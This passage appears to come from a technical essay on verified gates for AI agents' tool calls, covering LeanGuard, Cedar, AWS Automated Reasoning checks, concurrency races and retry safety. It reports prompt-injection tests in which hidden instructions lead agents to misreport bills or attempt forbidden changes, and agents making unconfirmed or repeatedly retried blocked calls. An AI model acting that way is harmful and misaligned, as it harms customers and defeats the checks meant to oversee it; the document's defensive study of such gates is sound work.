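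The gate reduced success on ordinary banking tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. In tests with the messaging service Slack, success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the agent often needs to use a link or name it has found by reading, and the rules can't distinguish these from an attacker's. Yu and colleagues have published their rules and results but not the software, so outsiders can't fully check how it makes decisions.

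### What AWS's 99% measures

The AWS tool in the airline study is part of a commercial service for checking what chatbots write. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a company uploads a policy document, and the service extracts variables and logical rules from it. Language models then translate each question and answer into the same logic, and the service checks the answer against the rules. The service only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to block or rewrite a bad answer.

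According to its documentation, the service does not protect against hidden instructions in the text, and a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In the documentation's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is real.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describes the method in more detail. The service labels an answer "valid" only if the policy and the stated facts entail it, and "satisfiable" if they merely permit it. In one example, a senior asks a chatbot whether 35.40 dollars is enough for a low-season visit to a park, and the chatbot answers no. The ordinary senior price is 35.75 dollars with tax, but buying discounted credits first lowers the total to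 35.34. The chatbot's answer is therefore satisfiable but not valid. Two Claude models wrongly judged it valid.

Under this scheme, the claim that a customer may cancel after 30 hours would also be classed as satisfiable. Winston and colleagues used the service's translation of the rules, but their own gate allowed anything satisfiable. The service also checks for contradictions before returning a result of valid, which avoids the problem of two conflicting balances.

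AWS advertises the service with a figure of 99%, as in the title of its announcement *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure in June 2026. None of these announcements names a test or defines accuracy.

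The closest match is a result that An and colleagues call soundness. They tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The answer was right in 1,131 of these and not valid in the other 558. The service approved 169 of the right answers and 10 of the others. Soundness is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals:

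1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%, because the service approved only 14.9% of the right answers. The advertised 99% is probably the soundness figure, which doesn't measure how well the service detects right answers, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards caution, and argue that a company can send unapproved answers back for revision or pass them to a person.

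Soundness here is a rate, whereas a logically sound check never approves a violation. At the measured rate, a million similar requests would produce about 6,000 wrong approvals. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 5.6% were wrong. A panel of three language-model judges, which approved an answer only when all three agreed, was wrong in 7.6% of its approvals but approved more than twice as many right answers. On this test, much of the service's advantage in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

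The service had written the policies for that test without human help. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the translation. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the service approved 20 of the 44 right answers instead of 11. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also says that results depend on how well a company defines its policy. But the Ryanair test contained only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. Only about a third of the test questions were new to the people who had corrected the translation.

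## A gate whose decision procedure is proved in Lean

The two airline gates rely on ordinary software to combine facts and rules, and nobody has proved that this software does what its designers intended. Both could also let a call through when a fact was missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that addresses both problems. Developers write its rules in the proof assistant Lean, and a machine-checked proof shows that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of those rules.

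### The path of a call

Suppose a bank puts LeanGuard in front of the running account's transfer tool. A transfer of 50.00 dollars then goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes an ordinary tool call. It never writes Lean code, rules or approvals.
2. An adapter, which is ordinary code for this particular bank, takes a snapshot of the bank's real records. It checks the form of the call and works out the facts that the rules need, here B = 10,000 and f = 200.
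3. The gate evaluates the rules on these facts and on a log of earlier calls.
4. If the rules allow the call, the gate records a reservation before the tool runs, so that the next check takes this transfer into account even if the money hasn't moved yet.
5. The tool runs, and the gate records success, failure or an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays and the gate doesn't retry the call.

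Text in a tool result never counts as a fact, so a note that the fee is waived today leaves f at 200. The customer's approval is a separate record, tied to the exact call and to the state of the account at that moment, and valid only once. For example, a "yes" to a transfer of 50.00 dollars can't authorise a transfer of 90.00 dollars or a second transfer of 50.00 dollars.

There are three kinds of rule. A permit places a call in an allowed class, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid blocks a call outright. The gate allows a call exactly when

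(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produces an error)

For the bank, a permit could cover transfers from the customer's own account, and a forbid could block transfers from frozen accounts. The requirements could be the customer's approval, x > 0 and x + f ≤ B.

The condition about errors matters when data is missing. If the record has no entry for whether the account is frozen, a carelessly written program may treat "frozen" as false and let the transfer through. LeanGuard treats the missing entry as an error and denies the call.

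### What the theorem covers

A decision procedure is a method that always ends with a yes or a no. To prove LeanGuard's procedure correct, Sankar and colleagues needed a separate definition of "correct".

A rule might require the customer to have stayed logged in since passing an identity check. The gate's program tests this by going back through the log, newest event first. The rule's separate definition, written in a standard logic for sequences of events, requires that some earlier event was a successful identity check and that the customer has been logged in ever since. A Lean proof shows that, for every possible log, the program returns "true" exactly when the definition is satisfied. The proof would fail if the program stopped one event too early.

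They then extended the proof to the whole decision, showing that any call the gate allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything while a customer waits.

The theorem protects the account only under three assumptions:

- The facts are faithful. If the adapter reads an old copy of the records that shows 1,000.00 dollars, the gate allows the transfer of 99.00.
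- Mediation is complete, so no payment, such as the bank's monthly charge, can bypass the gate.
- The specification is correct. The theorem holds for every policy, including one that leaves out the fee.

Even with the right requirement, the theorem covers single decisions and does not cover the balance. To conclude that the balance never becomes negative, the bank must also extend the induction proof for x + f ≤ B to every other action its policy permits. Sankar and colleagues did prove a property of this more specific kind for one of their policies. They showed that every call the policy admits uses a tool that people have reviewed, has a valid grant for each of its effects and, if it needs approval, carries an approval that nobody has used before.

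### Forbidden calls in τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues wrote policies for the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench. The policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks once in each of three setups. The first had no gate. In the second, the gate only reported that it had refused a call, and in the third it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

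| Setup | Forbidden calls that ran | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | at least 33 | 72.7% |
| Gate, refusal only | 0 | 68.9% |
| Gate with feedback | 0 | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same rules decided which calls could run and which counted as forbidden. The 33 is more informative, but it is probably too low, because the team found these calls by replaying the logs, when it could no longer check whether the customer had agreed. In the two setups with a gate, 338 of the refused calls were changes the customer hadn't confirmed.

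The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could easily be due to chance, but the effect varied by task. With feedback, success rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the airline and telecom tasks but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail. With 570 retail runs in each setup, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. Part of the drop may be due to a retail rule that lets a customer modify an order only once. This rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls in the two gated setups.

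Agents often retried a refused call. Without feedback, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions. LeanGuard returns the same decision whenever the facts and the log are the same, so a retry succeeds only if something relevant has changed, for example because the agent has now asked the customer. The agents met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times with feedback and 34 times without it.

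All five models come from one family, and the largest also simulated the customer. Larger models from other companies might make fewer forbidden calls or fail in other ways.

### Attacks on a read-only agent

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks give the harmful instruction straight to the agent, and indirect attacks hide it in material the agent reads. The team gave the agent permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. The gated setup included feedback.

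| Area | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate | Direct attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| All seven areas | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

Successful indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. In travel and finance, the gate stopped every direct attack but also every ordinary task, so a single line of code that refused every change would probably have done as well there. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zero success rates for direct attacks overstate the protection that a policy that permitted some changes would give.

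The policy for DTap can include checks on balances and budgets, but these could not affect the outcome in finance because every trade lacked permission, whatever the balance. A test of whether the gate can separate valid payments from attacks would need a policy that permits some payments.

Telecom is a better result for the gate, because the agent could still complete ordinary tasks, which rarely require changing records there. The 289 attacks that got through, across all areas and both types, did their harm in the text of the reply, for example by misreporting a bill, and changed no records. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it could block an overdraft but not stop the agent from telling the customer that the payment had gone through.

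### Where the judge and the gate disagreed

Sankar and colleagues also had an LLM judge check the τ²-bench conversations for calls that broke the benchmark's written policy. The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the five models. It flagged 9.7% of the conversations without a gate and 6.5% of those with the gate and feedback. Across the two gated setups, it flagged 182 calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed.

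The team sorted these calls by fixed criteria, and their explanations suggest which side was wrong:

| Subject of the disagreement | Calls | Which was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, where the gate had a recorded approval | 71 | Unclear, since some of the recorded approvals were faulty |
| Facts that the judge didn't see | 37 | Probably the judge |
| The order in which the agent handled requests | 23 | The judge, because the policy doesn't regulate this |
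| Transfers to a human agent | 23 | The gate's rules, if the transfer came too early |
| Consent, where the gate didn't require an approval | 18 | Unclear |
| Other calls, including some that only read data | 10 | Unclear |

In 18 cases, the judge objected when an agent switched on roaming, although the system's records showed that the customer's phone was abroad. The judge made this mistake because it had only the conversation, and the gate avoids it by reading the records.

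The gate could be wrong about what the customer had consented to. In these experiments, a separate model read the conversation and recorded approvals in place of a trusted confirmation screen. At least once, it recorded an approval without the customer's limit on the payment, so LeanGuard applied its rules correctly to a false fact. A bank could remove this source of error by using a real confirmation screen on which the customer approves the exact amount.

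The judge also caught omissions in the rules, such as the policy's limit on the total extra data a customer can buy. So a fallible judge is still useful behind a proved gate, because it can find rules that nobody wrote in Lean. But many of its objections were wrong, so they are only leads for a person to investigate.

### A repair with a proof

LeanGuard's rules are also Lean programs, so Lean can search for a similar call that they would allow. Let x be the proposed amount and C a finite list of alternatives. The search looks for an x′ in C such that

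(changing x to x′ is acceptable) ∧ (the gate allows x′)

In Sankar and colleagues' example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, which would bring the total to 130. Suppose the list of alternatives is 60, 50 and 40. The search rejects 60 and 50 because the totals would be 120 and 110, and it accepts 40 because 60 + 40 ≤ 100. It returns the new amount with a proof that the policy allows it, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

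If a transfer from the running account is for 99.00 dollars, the same search could cut it to 98.00. But if the customer is paying a bill of 99.00, a payment of 98.00 may be useless. The proof can't determine which changes are acceptable, so the developer has to write that condition, and it can be wrong like any other part of the specification.

The proof also applies only to the facts at the time of the search. If another payment goes out in the meantime, 98.00 may be too much, so the repaired call has to pass through the gate like any other.

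The team tried the search on 1,613 refusals from the τ²-bench runs. Most needed something other than a new value, such as an identity check or the customer's approval. For the 252 that a different value might have fixed, the search found and proved a repair in 88 cases, or 35%. In 64 of these, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The other six also changed the payment method or the bill, so the experiment gives little evidence about cutting an amount to fit a budget.

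The search ran after the conversations ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The repairs were therefore probably useful, although an agent that can correct its own call may also be more likely to get the rest of the task right.

### Cedar's proved model and tested code

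LeanGuard runs the same Lean definitions that its theorems describe. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took a different approach with Cedar, its open-source language for rules about who may do what. Cedar has permits and forbids but no separate requirements. It allows a request only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the software that applies these rules. One is a 1,673-line model in Lean. The team proved seven properties of this model, including that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The other version is the production code, almost 16,000 lines of Rust. Nobody has proved those properties of the Rust code. Instead, the team generates millions of random inputs and checks that both versions give the same answer.

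The proofs revealed 4 bugs, including a case in which the part of Cedar that checks policies for errors would never finish. Testing found 21. It missed others, including one in the Rust code for "in", the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group, because the random inputs never triggered it. A mistake in that code could make a rule about a group apply to the wrong people. AWS has fixed all the bugs on the list.

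Disselkoen and colleagues considered using the Lean version in production but decided against it because few programmers know Lean, it has few libraries, and faults in the C code it generates would be hard to trace. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make that code unsafe. LeanGuard avoids the gap between two versions, but it still depends on the compiler and on an adapter that nobody has proved correct.

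Cedar also handles errors differently from LeanGuard. According to its documentation, Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If the forbid rule on frozen accounts fails because the entry is missing, a permit rule can still let the transfer through. The designers feared that one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones would otherwise block every request. A company can reduce the risk by checking its rules in advance against a description of its data, or by having its own software refuse a request whenever Cedar reports an error.

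Companies have been able to use Cedar as a gate on agents' tool calls since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an example rule that permits refunds below 500 dollars. The amount comes from the model, but facts such as the customer's tier come from a login token that the model can't alter.

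Cedar has no loops or stored state, which makes its rules fast to apply and easy to analyse but also means that a rule can't keep a running total. Ten refunds of 499 dollars would each pass the 500-dollar rule unless other software adds them up and supplies the total. The balance rule likewise needs a trustworthy source for B.

Because the language is simple, a solver can compare two versions of a policy over every possible request. In one of AWS's examples, the analysis detects that an edit that seems to tighten a rule on discounts actually loosens it. The analysis can't determine which version the company wanted, so the correctness of the specification remains an assumption. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model writes policies and repairs them using the solver's findings. The resulting policies were equivalent to the reference in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model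 generated policies directly.

AWS's public claims are sometimes broader than its proofs. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, two AWS executives say that Lean proves the policy language correct, which is reasonable if they mean the Lean model of the language. One of them, Byron Cook, adds that proof "gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave". The proofs about Cedar don't cover a whole system. For example, if a company enters a limit of 5,000 when it meant 500, Cedar will enforce 5,000.

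### A design for trading agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes stronger claims for the Lean-Agent Protocol, a proposed gate for agents in finance. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the gate turns the claim that the trade obeys the rules into a mathematical statement. The trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that statement.

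This is a design and a plan for building it, with no measurements of its own. The first phase of the plan would compare the gate's verdicts with those of human reviewers to measure how often the translation is wrong. Rashie nevertheless promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and a system that is "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

The design's own discussion of security contradicts this. It names the translation as the main weakness, because an attacker who gets Aristotle to map a banned action to a permitted one could obtain a valid proof for a forbidden trade. The same could happen by accident. If Aristotle translates "available daily capital" as the firm's total capital, the code compiles and every proof is sound, but the limit is too high. Rashie would also run the software in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, but this doesn't help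 here because an approved order has to leave the sandbox to reach the market.

If the rules become axioms in Lean's sense, as Rashie's wording suggests, another danger is that they may contradict each other. Lean accepts axioms without proof and doesn't check whether they are consistent. Two contradictory axioms would allow a proof that any trade is allowed, much as two contradictory balances made every query to Z3 unsatisfiable. LeanGuard's build process rejects any theorem about the gate that depends on a non-standard axiom.

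Rashie's comparison of products gives the protocol's time as about 5 microseconds per verification, a figure borrowed from AWS. In AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, 5 microseconds is the average time Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate one test input, which involves no proof checking. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the model took 185 seconds.

Each trade has new numbers, so the protocol needs a new proof for each one, which a program must construct before the kernel can check it. The closest available measurement comes from the repairs in the LeanGuard study. The kernel took a median of 8 milliseconds to check a repair, 1,600 times as long as 5 microseconds, excluding the more than 40 seconds needed to load Lean and its mathematical library for each batch. A bank transfer can easily wait 8 milliseconds, but Rashie proposes the protocol for high-frequency trading,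 where such a delay could matter. LeanGuard avoids the delay in its ordinary checks because it proves the procedure once and then only runs it.

### "Refuted" and "not proved"

The Lean-Agent Protocol labels every trade "proven" if the kernel verifies the proof and "refuted" if it can't. But refuting a statement means proving its negation, not just failing to prove it.

For a transfer of 99.00 dollars from the running account, Lean can prove that 9,900 + 200 > 10,000, which refutes the claim that the balance covers the transfer. If the balance is missing from the facts, though, Lean can prove neither that claim nor its negation. A proof search may also fail on a true statement because it runs out of time or lacks a fact it needs. Likewise, if the repair search finds no repair among its candidates, one may still exist.

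A gate that requires a proof blocks the transfer in all of these cases, so the difference between them affects only the reason the gate reports. LeanGuard's record of a refusal lists errors separately from false requirements, so the agent can tell that it should look for the missing balance.

Rashie wants to turn failed proofs into the explanations that US law requires when a lender refuses credit. One example rule requires an applicant's debts to be below 43% of income. If the proof fails because the income figure is missing, a notice that the applicant's debts are too high would be false. The lender can give that reason only if it has proved that the debts are at least 43% of income.

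## Two transfers checked against the same balance

The proof of the withdraw function holds only if each call finishes before the next begins. Companies often run several agents at once, and two of them can check their transfers against the same balance.

Suppose an account holds 100 dollars and, to keep the sums short, pays no fee. Two agents each want to send 70 dollars. Each reads the balance, tests x ≤ B, and then has the bank subtract the amount:

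| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 ≤ 100, so the check passes | | 100 |
| 4 | | 70 ≤ 100, so the check passes | 100 |
| 5 | Subtracts 70 | | 30 |
| 6 | | Subtracts 70 | −40 |

Both comparisons are correct for the balance the agents read, but that balance was out of date by step 6. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because a fact can change between the check and the action that relies on it.

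There are 20 ways to interleave the two agents' steps while keeping each agent's steps in order. Only the two in which one agent finishes before the other starts are safe. The other 18 leave a balance of −40. Ordinary tests can miss the flaw because requests that arrive minutes apart nearly always run in a safe order.

If each agent calculates the new balance itself and stores the result, both store 30. The account then shows 30 dollars, although 140 have left it. This is a lost update, and the rule B ≥ 0 can't detect it.

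### Why the gap is longer for agents

Ordinary software can read a balance and update it within milliseconds. An agent generates text between the two steps, which takes seconds to minutes (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CoAgent*). The balance in the agent's context also stays the same unless something prompts the agent to read it again.

In one of their tests, an agent replaced a faulty software version on several running services while a second agent set up a copy of one of those services. The second agent read the version number before the first had corrected it. Both reported success, but the new copy ran the faulty version. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started. A more capable model would not have helped, because each step was reasonable given what the agent had read. Across ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict, agents without coordination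 got the right result in 13% of trials.

How often this happens depends on the workload. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) found that agents wrote results based on outdated data at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads. Khan designed the first and last workloads to be extreme, so their rates don't show how common the problem is in practice.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test of 66 tasks for this kind of flaw. They rewrote prompts, monitored the state for changes and fused tools, which together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

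### Write skew

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that either all take effect or have no effect. Under snapshot isolation, a common setting, each transaction reads the data as it was when the transaction started. If two overlapping transactions change the same record, only the first to commit (make its changes permanent) succeeds. This would stop the second transfer of 70 if each agent did its read and subtraction in a single transaction.

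It doesn't protect a rule that covers two records. Suppose the customer has two accounts with 50 dollars in each, and the bank lets either one go negative as long as their total does not. Agent 1 reads both balances, finds a total of 100, and takes 70 from the first account. At the same time, agent 2 reads the same balances and takes 70 from the second. The transactions change different records, so the database commits both. Each account ends at −20, and the total is −40. Database researchers call this write skew.

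A stronger setting, serializable isolation, guarantees the same outcome as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Whichever agent went second would find a total of 30 and refuse the transfer.

### Deposits can run separately, withdrawals cannot

Making transactions wait for each other is slow. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when this waiting is necessary in databases with several copies of the data. Each copy accepts requests on its own, and the copies merge their changes later. A rule is safe without coordination exactly when merging two valid copies with a common starting point always gives a valid result. Bailis and colleagues call this property invariant confluence.

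Merging two copies of a balance means adding the changes from both to the starting balance B. If one copy receives a deposit of a and the other a deposit of b, the merged balance is B + a + b, which can't be negative if B wasn't. If each copy instead approves a withdrawal of 70 from 100, each shows a valid balance of 30, but the merged balance is 100 − 70 − 70 = −40.

A better database can't avoid this. Suppose it guarantees that every copy always satisfies the rule, that each copy approves any transfer its own data allows, that the copies eventually agree, and that no transfer waits for another. If the connection between two copies fails and each then receives a transfer of 70, both must approve, because neither has a record of the other's transfer. When the connection returns, the copies must agree on a balance that includes both transfers, which is −40. The bank therefore has to give up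 one of the four guarantees, for example by making some transfers wait.

Bailis and colleagues also measured how much coordination slows a database. For simple updates to records on eight servers, their database handled about 12 million transactions per second without coordination and 1.1 million with locks. If servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on each transaction, the delay limits conflicting transactions to about 12 per second. That rate would be too slow for a busy shop but is more than enough for one customer's account.

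### Flexcoin and the online shops

Flexcoin, a Canadian Bitcoin exchange, closed in March 2014 after a theft of this kind. It lost 896 bitcoins, according to its statement quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Bitcoin bank Flexcoin shuts down after attackers loot 570000 from hot wallet* (2014). DW's *Flexcoin falls to hacker heist* (2014) valued them at about 600,000 dollars. According to a longer extract from the statement in IT World Canada's *Flexcoin says exchange was hacked through software code flaw*, the attacker opened an account, deposited some coins, and sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move them to another account. The transfers went through "before balances were updated" and overdrew the sending account. The attacker repeated this through several accounts and then withdrew the coins.

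With the numbers above, two transfers of 70 to a second account leave −40 in the first account and 140 in the second. The total is still 100, so even the conservation rule holds. But the thief can withdraw the 140, abandon the overdrawn account, and start the next round with more money.

This explanation comes from Flexcoin itself, and the quoted extracts contain no code. Warszawski and Bailis (2017) write in *ACIDRain* that all users lost their bitcoins, but according to Flexcoin's statement, the attacker could not reach coins in offline storage, and these would go back to their owners.

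Warszawski and Bailis looked for similar flaws in 12 popular programs for running online shops. They installed each program on a test machine, recorded its database queries during ordinary purchases, and used a tool to find which requests could interfere with each other. They then tried the possible attacks by hand, and 22 worked, affecting 11 of the 12 programs. Nine corrupted stock counts, eight let a customer overspend a gift card, and five let a customer add goods during checkout without paying for them.

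About two million websites used these programs, but the researchers didn't attack any live shops, so it's unclear how many were exposed. They slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds in eight of the attacks. However, a user of one program, Magento, reported a product with a stock of −14, which is some evidence that the problem occurred in real use.

Five of the flaws came from weak default settings in the database. The other 17 would have remained even under the strongest setting, because the programs didn't put the check and the change in one transaction. Magento locked the stock record before changing it, but had already read the stock level for its check outside the transaction. An agent's gate can easily have the same flaw. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomix* that locking each tool call separately leaves a gap between the call that reads and the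 call that writes.

### One transaction for the check and the debit

The most direct fix is to put the read, the comparison and the subtraction in one serializable transaction. Agent 1's transaction reads 100, subtracts 70 and commits. Agent 2's transaction has to wait or start again, then reads 30 and rejects the transfer. The proof for single calls is now enough, because the result is the same as if the calls had run one at a time in some order, and each call keeps the balance at or above zero.

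The overhead depends on whether the agent generates text inside the transaction. If an agent locks the account for 30 seconds while it generates text, the account can handle at most two transfers a minute. Lyu and colleagues measured this overhead on their ten pairs of tasks involving office software and server management. With locks, agents blocked each other completely an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents that took turns. Letting both agents run and restarting one if they conflicted was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Khan found that locking used up to 2.3 times as many tokens, but that a method that checks for conflicts at the end added only about 8% on one workload.

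The agent doesn't need to hold the lock while it reasons if the only rule to enforce is the balance rule. The transfer tool repeats the check when the request arrives and needs the lock only for as long as the database update takes. The agent's earlier check then only helps it avoid proposing transfers that will fail.

This protects the balance but not the agent's plan. An agent may decide to pay a supplier 70 dollars because the remaining 30 would cover a phone bill. If another payment has already taken 20 dollars, the transfer still passes, but the money left no longer covers the phone bill. CoAgent handles such cases by telling an agent when something it has read changes, so that the agent can adjust its plan. Agents misjudged whether a change mattered in 5 of 100 trials. Because a payment can't be undone, CoAgent holds it until every agent ahead of the paying one in a fixed order has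 finished, though none of the tests included payments.

### A limit in the ledger

The bank can instead have its ledger reject any change that would make a balance negative. Both agents read 100 and pass their own checks. The first subtraction leaves 30, and the ledger rejects the second because 30 − 70 is below zero.

This works even if every agent's check is faulty, but the refusal comes late. If agent 2 has already told a supplier the money is on its way, or another system has already sent it, the ledger can't undo that. The ledger also has to do the subtraction itself. If agent 2 submits a new balance of 30 that it calculated earlier, the value passes the limit, causing a lost update. A separate limit on each account can't enforce a rule about the total of two accounts.

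### Reserving the money first

With reservation, also called escrow, the bank sets the money aside before it sends a transfer. Let R be the total that is currently reserved. A new transfer of x has to satisfy x ≤ B − R, and if it does, the bank adds x to R in the same step:

| Event | Balance B | Reserved R | Available B − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent 1 reserves 70 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
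| Agent 2 asks for 70, and the bank refuses | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Agent 1's transfer succeeds | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If agent 1's transfer fails instead, R returns to zero and the whole 100 is available again. Agent 2 will have been refused money it could have had, which is the main drawback of this method. Making the reservation still requires a short transaction, but the slow transfer can happen outside it.

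The bank could also split the balance in advance and give each agent 50 dollars to spend. The agents would then never have to wait for each other, but both transfers of 70 would fail, even though the account could have covered one. With the split, a copy is no longer guaranteed to approve every transfer its data allows.

### A timeout, and a retry that pays twice

A transfer can also conflict with its own retry. Suppose an agent sends 40 dollars from the account, the bank pays, and the reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout and tries again. The bank pays another 40 dollars, and the balance falls to 20. The account isn't overdrawn, so the balance rule doesn't catch the double payment. If the transfer is for 70 dollars instead, the bank refuses the retry because only 30 dollars are left, and the agent may report that the payment failed when the first attempt succeeded.

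Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper around each tool to prevent this. After a timeout, the wrapper looks up whether the action took effect. The answer can be yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper retries only if it is no. This can still repeat a payment if the lookup reads an old copy of the records that doesn't show the payment yet. The wrapper therefore also attaches an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at the action. A bank that supports these keys carries out at most one request per key.

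The key has to identify the payment the customer wanted. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a time interval. If the agent proposes the same transfer again in the next interval, the transfer gets a new key and the bank pays twice. But if the customer wants to send 40 dollars to the same person twice within one interval, both payments get the same key and the bank makes only the first. Giving each payment order its own number at the start would avoid both problems.

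Another weakness is that the published procedure returns "failure" if the answer is still unknown after the last attempt. An agent could take this as a reason to pay again. For payments, the procedure should return "unknown" and keep the money reserved, as LeanGuard does. If the bank releases the 70 dollars after a timeout and lets agent 2 reserve them, the first transfer may still go through, leaving the account at −40 after all.

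In 300 simulated runs on two office tasks, the agent with the wrapper took fewer duplicate actions than the comparison agent and completed about as many tasks. The comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking, so the improvement over a more careful agent would probably be smaller.

Atomix delays actions that it can't undo, such as transfers, until the agent's group of related steps is complete and no earlier conflicting work remains. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 30 retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. It completed 17 without leftover or duplicate effects, compared with 16 for a simpler method that restores a saved state and replays the work. Most of the other methods completed at most two. Restoring a saved state can't recall a sent email. In a separate test of emails, Atomix sent all 500 that should have gone out and blocked all 500 that should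 not.

### A proof over every interleaving

For simultaneous transfers, the induction fails because B ≥ 0 is too weak. After step 5 of the first example, the balance is 30, which satisfies B ≥ 0, but agent 2 has already passed its check, and its next step takes the balance to −40. The proof therefore has to include what each agent has read and which step it has reached, as well as the balance.

The proof needs a stronger invariant. Let R now stand for the total of all transfers that have passed the check but not yet left the account, whether or not the bank records it. The invariant is:

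0 ≤ R ≤ B

The original check, x ≤ B, lets the invariant fail at step 4, where R rises to 140 while B is 100. The reservation check, x ≤ B − R, preserves it because the new value of R, R + x, is then at most B. A successful transfer lowers both B and R by x, a failed one lowers only R, and a deposit only raises B. The invariant therefore holds after every step, whatever the order of the steps.

This argument also works for any number of agents. Ten agents with three steps each can interleave their steps in about 4 × 10²⁴ orders, too many to test. A program called a model checker can avoid some repetition by exploring states instead of orders. A model checker explored all 20.8 million states of a three-agent model of *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating agents that share data, but the run with four agents used a reduced model.

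The proof assumes that nothing can happen between checking x ≤ B − R and adding x to R. In practice, the database has to guarantee this. If an administrator switches it to a weaker isolation setting, two agents may be able to reserve the same money, even though the proved code hasn't changed. Khan's machine-checked proofs about agent software similarly rely on the computer's locks working as specified.

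## From one verified plan to an open-ended set of actions

A gate that checks one call at a time can leave a job half done. Suppose a customer with 100.00 dollars asks an agent to pay 60.00 to a landlord and 50.00 to an electricity company. The gate allows the payment to the landlord, which leaves 38.00 after the 2.00 fee, and then blocks the payment to the electricity company. The balance stays above zero, but the customer might have preferred to pay only the electricity bill.

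*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such problems before the agent calls any tool, by trying to prove that the whole plan obeys the rules.

### States, guards and proof conditions

A language model writes the plan in a small programming language. The plan consists of states, which are stages of the job, and transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call. It may also have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the transition can run. The plan ends either in an accepting state, when the agent has finished the task, or in a halting state, when it can't safely continue.

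One example plan for cancelling a flight looks up the booking, calculates its age in hours, and cancels it if the age is at most 24. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so it fails verification, and the model has to repair it using a description of the error. In the main tests, the model could retry up to eight times.

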